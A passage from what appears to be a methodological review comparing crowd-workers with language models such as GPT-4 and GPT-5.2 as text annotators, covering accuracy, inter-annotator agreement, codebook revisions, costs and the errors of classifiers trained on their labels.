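The workers' side of the comparison is weaker. Gilardi and colleagues selected workers by Amazon's "Masters" label, an approval rate above 90% and at least 50 accepted tasks. They don't mention giving a qualification test or removing careless workers during the task, and they didn't combine the workers' labels. Majority voting alone would have done little to close the gap with the model, though better screening might have helped more. For example, if a model is right 80% of the time on a two-label task and each worker 55%, a majority of five independent workers is right only 59% of the time.

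### GPT-4 against a managed crowd

He, Huang and colleagues (2024) made this criticism of several comparisons, including Gilardi and colleagues', in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*. They then ran a crowd the way an experienced researcher would. They split the abstracts of 200 biomedical papers, all from 2022 or later, into 3,177 fragments, and annotators labelled each fragment as background, purpose, method, findings or other.

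Workers had to pass a paid qualification task with a tutorial video. Twenty workers labelled each fragment in each of two interfaces, and 415 people took part in all. After each batch of 50 abstracts, the researchers compared the workers' labels with one researcher's labels for ten abstracts, read the weakest workers' answers and barred people who were consistently wrong or seemed to be spamming. GPT-4 received the workers' instructions and the full abstract, and its label was the majority label from five runs. A pathologist who had helped design the categories supplied the reference labels.

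| Labels from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of all workers | 44.2% |
| Majority vote without the barred workers | 49.0% |
| Workers weighted by estimated reliability, without the barred workers | 81.5% |
| GPT-4 | 83.6% |
| A second expert, a doctoral student in informatics | 85.9% |
| GPT-4 and the weighted workers together | 87.5% |

(The workers' figures are for the better of the two interfaces.)

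The majority vote did badly because most workers labelled only 20% to 30% of the fragments correctly, when random guessing among the five labels would get 20% right. Their errors also tended towards the same label. For every fragment that the vote correctly labelled "purpose", it wrongly gave that label to about eight others.

The best result came from a simpler form of Dawid and Skene's method, which gives each worker a single accuracy instead of a full table of errors. With *K* labels, equally common classes and errors spread evenly over the wrong labels, a vote from a worker with accuracy *q* has the weight

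$$\ln\frac{(K-1)\,q}{1-q}$$

With five labels, a worker who guesses at random has a weight of 0, one who is right 30% of the time has 0.54, and one who is right 80% of the time has 2.77. One worker who is right 80% of the time counts for about as much as five who are right 30% of the time.

The 81.5% is the best result from 48 combinations of interface, weighting method and treatment of barred workers, and finding it required the reference labels. A researcher without those labels could easily have chosen a much worse combination. The same weighting method reached only 51.7% with the barred workers included, though another method, MACE, which estimates whether each worker is spamming, reached about 80% with or without them. Picking the best result afterwards favours the workers, but GPT-4 still beat them by two points.

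Adding GPT-4 to the crowd as one more worker gave the highest accuracy, above the second expert's. The gain came mainly from fragments that reported findings. The weighted crowd found 85% of these and GPT-4 found 78%, so the workers could correct some of GPT-4's misses. But with six of the eight ways of combining labels, the mixture was less accurate than GPT-4 alone, and adding more workers generally lowered the mixture's accuracy.

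He and colleagues also sorted 200 disagreements with the reference on each side by likely cause.

| Likely cause | Weighted crowd | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The fragment fits two labels | 32.5% | 41% |
| The fragment needs its context | 13.5% | 26.5% |
| The fragment is very short | 8.5% | 14.5% |
| A misleading keyword | 4.5% | 3% |
| Other or unclear | 41% | 15% |

One researcher sorted the errors alone, so the percentages are rough. But most of GPT-4's errors had a visible source in the text, while a large share of the crowd's did not, as one would expect if slips caused many of the crowd's errors.

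This is the fairest to the crowd of all the direct comparisons, but it covers only one task, and the researchers couldn't rule out that some workers used a language model. The crowd cost $4,508, including the qualification tasks, while GPT-4 cost $122. At those prices, few projects would choose the crowd alone even if it had been two points better.

### Fourteen tasks with one codebook each

Both of these studies had to treat someone's labels as correct. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, avoided this by measuring agreement. If a model's labels match people's as often as people's match each other's, and the mismatches fall on the same texts, then the labels give no evidence that the model is the worse annotator. They call this observational equivalence.

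One comparison used a yes-or-no question from each of 14 published political science studies, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent or whether a condition on a World Bank loan concerns fiscal policy. The researchers included one task, deciding whether a speech at the United Nations treats climate change as a threat to security, because they expected it to be hard for models. For every task, three doctoral students with training in political science labelled the same 100 randomly chosen texts without discussing them. Thirteen models labelled the same texts using the same codebook. The oldest was Mistral 7B, from May 2024, and the newest was GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

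The students' agreement varied widely by task. Alpha was 0.87 for attacks on opponents and −0.02, no better than chance, for whether a parliamentary speech used emotive rhetoric. Nakamura and colleagues therefore divided the tasks into two halves.

| | Students with each other (alpha) | Models with students, all but Mistral 7B (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks on which students agreed more | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
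| Seven tasks on which students agreed less | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The models tended to agree more with the students on tasks where the students agreed more with each other. Some of the low alpha values are due to rare labels. In four tasks, fewer than 14% of the labels were "yes", and the students' alpha was below 0.45 even though they gave the same label more than 85% of the time.

On the harder tasks, the models agreed with the students slightly more than the students agreed with each other. A less erratic annotator would produce this result. If three people each choose correctly between two labels on 80% of texts and err independently, any two of them will agree on 68%, while an annotator who is always right will agree with each of them on 80%. A model that always gave the most common reading would have a similar advantage.

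Agreement can't reveal errors that everyone makes, though, so the study shows only that the models were about as good as these students at reproducing a shared interpretation of the codebook, which may have been wrong.

### The texts that divide everyone

The students were unanimous on 1,005 of the 1,400 texts. To see whether models did worse on the rest, Nakamura and colleagues set aside one student at a time and checked whether the other two agreed. In the more reliable tasks, the models matched the student set aside on 89% of texts when the other two agreed and on 66% when they didn't. In the less reliable tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%. The models also disagreed with each other much more on texts where the students had disagreed.

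One such text is a speech about the Maldives that describes global warming as a threat to its people's survival. The codebook's criteria were mentions of conflict, instability or the UN Security Council, and it listed existential harm as a borderline case, so both answers are defensible.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the texts and codebooks rather than from errors peculiar to models. That is plausible for texts like this one, but shared disagreement doesn't prove ambiguity. People and models may also disagree about a long, convoluted passage that has only one correct label, because it is easy to get wrong. Consistent with this, the students disagreed more on longer texts.

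Evidence from outside experts supports the ambiguity explanation. Five political scientists, two who work on climate security and three on fiscal policy, each labelled 20 texts from the task in their field. Half were the texts on which the models agreed most, and half were those on which they agreed least. The table shows how often the experts agreed with each other and with the other groups.

| Experts compared with | Texts on which models agreed | Texts on which models split |
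|---|---|---|
| Each other | 93% | 60% |
| The students | 90% | 56% |
| The models | 90% | 56% |
| Crowd-workers | 68% | 66% |

The experts disagreed about the contested texts too, so knowing the subject didn't settle them. The crowd-workers differed from the experts on nearly a third of the texts that gave nobody else much trouble, which looks more like slips or skipped instructions than ambiguity. On the contested texts, they matched the experts at least as often as the students or the models did. Each column covers only 20 texts, so small differences between its figures mean little.

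### A clearer codebook

One task used memos from Cold War crises and asked whether a text was mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. Agreement among the students was low (alpha 0.27), so one of them wrote a more detailed codebook, and the students and models labelled the same 100 texts again. The students' alpha rose to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the students, several with alphas between 0.54 and 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, two of the smallest models, did worse, possibly because the longer instructions were harder for them to apply.

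Nakamura and colleagues say the revision added clearer definitions, more explicit rules and guidance for mixed cases. But the two codebooks printed in their appendix differ mainly in four worked examples, two of political texts and two of military ones. The examples may therefore have had most of the effect, as they did on the question writers Parmar and colleagues studied.

The students had also seen the texts before, and by the second round they had a good idea of which parts were difficult. That could have raised their agreement regardless of the new codebook. The crowd experiment avoids this problem because separate groups of workers used the old codebook (10 workers) and the new one (12 workers) on the same 20 texts. Alpha among the workers rose from 0.05 to 0.36. Their agreement with the students rose only from 60% to 66%, which could be chance. The new codebook therefore probably helped,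 though this is one task with very few workers.

### The 165 crowd-workers

The workers came from the platform CloudResearch Connect. All were native English speakers in the United States who had an approval rate of at least 95% and had passed attention and bot checks. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to discourage them from using a language model. Each worker read one codebook and labelled 20 texts in random order, which took a median of 13 minutes.

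On these texts, alpha averaged 0.20 between a worker and a student and 0.33 between a model and a student. The models agreed with the students more than the workers did in 11 of the 14 tasks. On climate security, workers scored 0.02 and models 0.36. Workers scored higher than models, 0.43 to 0.22, on whether descriptions of Chinese state media videos portrayed Western countries as dysfunctional. Workers' education, political knowledge and time on the survey didn't reliably predict how well they agreed with the students once the researchers accounted for the task.

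The crowd result is weaker than the result about the students because of how the texts were chosen. Each task used 20 texts, the ten on which the models agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. A random sample would contain far fewer texts on which the models disagree, and the workers fell furthest behind on the easy texts, so their shortfall might be larger in an ordinary project. But choosing texts on which all the models agree excludes easy texts that some models got wrong, which makes the models look better. These two effects bias the comparison in opposite directions, and the published figures don't show which is larger.

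Like Gilardi and colleagues' study, this comparison treats workers as individuals, although 10 to 13 people labelled each text, which is enough for a majority vote. Elsewhere in the paper, combining the students' labels by majority vote raised the models' agreement with them by 0.08, and combining the models' labels raised it by 0.07. A vote among workers, who are noisier, might have closed much of the 0.13 gap.

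### Whether the students were a fair benchmark

The three students were the researchers themselves, so they knew what they hoped to find. Having designed the study together, they might also have read a codebook more alike than strangers would, which would make the test harder for the models. In three tasks that had labels from the original studies, the students disagreed with those labels no more than they disagreed with each other, so their readings were not unusual.

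The human annotators also had no training round, pilot or discussion. Nakamura and colleagues chose this so that people would have no information the models lacked, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. "As reliable as people" here means as reliable as careful people working from a short written codebook, which is a lower standard than a research team aims for when it trains its coders for weeks.

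GPT-5.5 helped draft the 14 codebooks and was also one of the 13 models, so the instructions might have suited it, or language models in general. The students checked every part of each codebook against the published article, but a second test, which used codebooks that other researchers had written, is a better safeguard.

| Task | Original coders with each other (alpha) | Two of the best models with the original coders (alpha) |
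|---|---|---|
| Is a manifesto sentence about economic policy, social policy or neither? | 0.45 | 0.44 and 0.44 |
| Is a manifesto sentence nostalgic? | 0.56 | 0.54 and 0.57 |
| Which of 12 kinds of political violence does a report describe? | Not available | 0.64 and 0.67 |

The models did as well as the original coders in the two tasks that allow the comparison. In the third task, which uses the BFRS data on Pakistan, the students' alpha with the original labels was 0.46, well below the models'. The dataset is public, so some of its labels may have been in the models' training data. The main result doesn't seem to depend on GPT-5.5's codebooks.

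### Judging labels by the classifiers they train

Many projects collect labels to train a classifier, a smaller program that labels the rest of the data. Two studies from 2026 judged annotators by the classifiers trained on their labels.

Donhauser and colleagues compared labels for 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews. Crowd-workers, students and the model Gemma 3 labelled the sentences, and one expert revised an existing set of labels. Three crowd-workers and three students labelled each sentence, while Gemma 3 received 30 labelled examples and labelled each sentence five times. The researchers combined each group's labels by vote. In the easier task, annotators chose the topic and the sentiment. In the harder one, they also marked the words that named the thing being reviewed. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for agreement within each group and for one classifier, a fine-tuned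 Llama model, on sentences that two other experts had labelled.

| Labels from | Easier task: agreement | Easier task: classifier | Harder task: agreement | Harder task: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd-workers | 79 | 85.6 | 32 | 65.5 |
| Students | 63 | 85.7 | 51 | 69.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 97 | 84.9 | 90 | 66.2 |
| One expert | – | 86.4 | – | 71.5 |

The students' low agreement on the easier task comes mostly from two of the five batches, where it was about 51, compared with 82 to 85 in the other three. This fits the misreading described earlier, in which two students labelled every topic in every sentence. The scores suggest that one of the three students in each of those batches misread the rule. The other two would then have outvoted that student, which would explain why the misreading did so little damage to the classifier. If two students in the same batch had made the mistake,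 their wrong labels would have won the vote.

The researchers then added a warning about this mistake to the crowd-workers' instructions. Because the crowd-workers had better instructions than the students, their higher agreement on the easier task is not evidence that they read more carefully.

Gemma 3's near-perfect agreement, again between runs of one model, didn't lead to better classifiers. On the harder task, its labels trained a better Llama model than the crowd's but a worse one than the students'. A different classifier scored higher with Gemma's labels (60.7) than with the students' (56.8). The crowd's labels gave the worst results in both cases, probably because workers often marked too many words or only part of a phrase. The expert had the advantage of using the same revised guidelines as the people who labelled the test sentences.

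### Similar accuracy, different errors

Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, collected comments from the TikTok accounts of German political parties. Annotators had to distinguish hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy. In a pilot that posed this as a single question, they agreed little more than chance would predict (kappa 0.18). The researchers then split the question in two: does the comment refer to immigrants or immigration policy, and if so, does it portray immigrants negatively? Agreement improved to an alpha between 0.43 and 0.49.

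Splitting the question also lowered the share of comments that GPT-5.2 marked as hostile, from 30% to 22%. On comments about welfare and jobs, its rate fell from 62% to 34%, almost exactly the workers' rate. With a single question, GPT-5.2 seems to have labeled negative comments as hostile when they contained immigration words. The better instructions helped both the workers and the model, as the revised codebook did in the study of Cold War memos.

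Six crowd-workers who had passed a qualification test labelled 5,000 comments by answering two questions about each. At least three workers labelled each of the 1,200 comments in the test set, and one worker labelled each of the other 3,800. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, a large open-weight model, answered the same questions about almost 26,000 comments. Hakimi and colleagues then trained four kinds of classifier on each set of labels.

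| Training labels from | Average macro-F1 | False alarms per missed comment | Share of errors made with over 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, 3,800 comments | 0.732 | 2.1 | 2% to 14% |
| GPT-5.2, 24,774 comments | 0.750 | 2.2 | 11% to 30% |
| Qwen3.5, almost as many | 0.735 | 3.2 | 21% to 39% |

The three classifiers have similar accuracy scores but make different errors. The one trained on Qwen3.5's labels more often labels harmless comments as hostile. A platform that used it would remove more legitimate criticism of immigration policy than one that used the classifier trained on GPT-5.2's labels, and this would be hard to see from the accuracy scores. Both classifiers trained on model labels were also more often confident when wrong, so a moderator who reviews only low-confidence cases would catch fewer of their mistakes.

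These are the classifiers' errors, which may differ from those in the models' own labels. A direct comparison of the labels by topic found that both models marked hostility in comments about border control more often than the workers did, by 49 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 55 for Qwen3.5. In a group of only 22 comments full of metaphors of rejection, GPT-5.2 matched the workers' rate exactly, while Qwen3.5 exceeded it by 36 points.

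The overall match between GPT-5.2 and the workers is weaker than it seems. GPT-5.2 marked 21.8% of all the comments as hostile, and the workers marked 21.7% of the test comments. But for the test, the researchers deliberately oversampled comments that GPT-5.2 had marked as hostile when asked one question. A rough correction for this puts the workers' rate on the whole collection at about 17%. The workers confirmed only 61% of the comments that GPT-5.2 marked as hostile when asked two questions.

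The test labels are the workers' majority vote, which favours classifiers that share the workers' views. An independent expert agreed with that vote on 88% of a sample of 120 comments, which suggests that it is a reasonable reference but not a neutral one. Two other features favour the models. Each of the workers' training labels came from one person, so their mistakes stayed in the data, and the models supplied more than six times as many labels. With 3,800 labels each, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels scored 0.739 on average, those trained on the workers' 0.732 and those trained on Qwen3.5's 0.710. The models' larger supply is still an advantage in practice, because GPT-5.2 labelled the whole collection for $28, while the workers cost $416.

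### What none of them tested

The five studies made different compromises.

| | Instructions | Reference | How workers' labels counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilardi and colleagues | Identical | Trained students | One at a time |
| He and colleagues | Identical | One expert | Screened and combined |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Identical | None; agreement with three students | One at a time |
| Donhauser and colleagues | Similar, with 30 labelled examples for the model | Two experts | Vote of three |
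| Hakimi and colleagues | The same two questions | The workers' own majority | One per training comment, a vote for the test |

GPT-4 beat the best crowd result by two points in 2023. Newer models would probably beat it by more, but no study has compared a crowd as well managed as He and colleagues' with models as recent as Nakamura and colleagues'.

None of these studies tested both crowd-workers and models over long sessions. Nakamura and colleagues kept their task short, partly to prevent fatigue, and their workers finished in about 13 minutes. Gilardi and colleagues gave the model one text per chat. Pipal and colleagues later put up to 1,000 tweets on the same subject into one prompt, but they did not compare the model with crowd-workers.

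None of these studies asked both crowd-workers and models to label the same items again after a delay. Researchers ran GPT-4, ChatGPT and Gemma 3 repeatedly but did not retest the workers. Without retests or written reasons, the studies can't show how many errors were slips and how many were misreadings. He et al. came closest by sorting disagreements by likely cause, but they left 41% of the crowd's disagreements unexplained.

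Data from the TikTok study may already contain some of the missing evidence about fatigue. The study's main round took each worker about three hours, and each would have labelled roughly 1,100 comments if the work was shared equally. Hakimi and colleagues report no analysis of how the labels changed over that time. If the comments were shown in random order and the platform recorded the time of each label, an expert could label a few hundred of the comments and check whether the workers' accuracy fell in the third hour.
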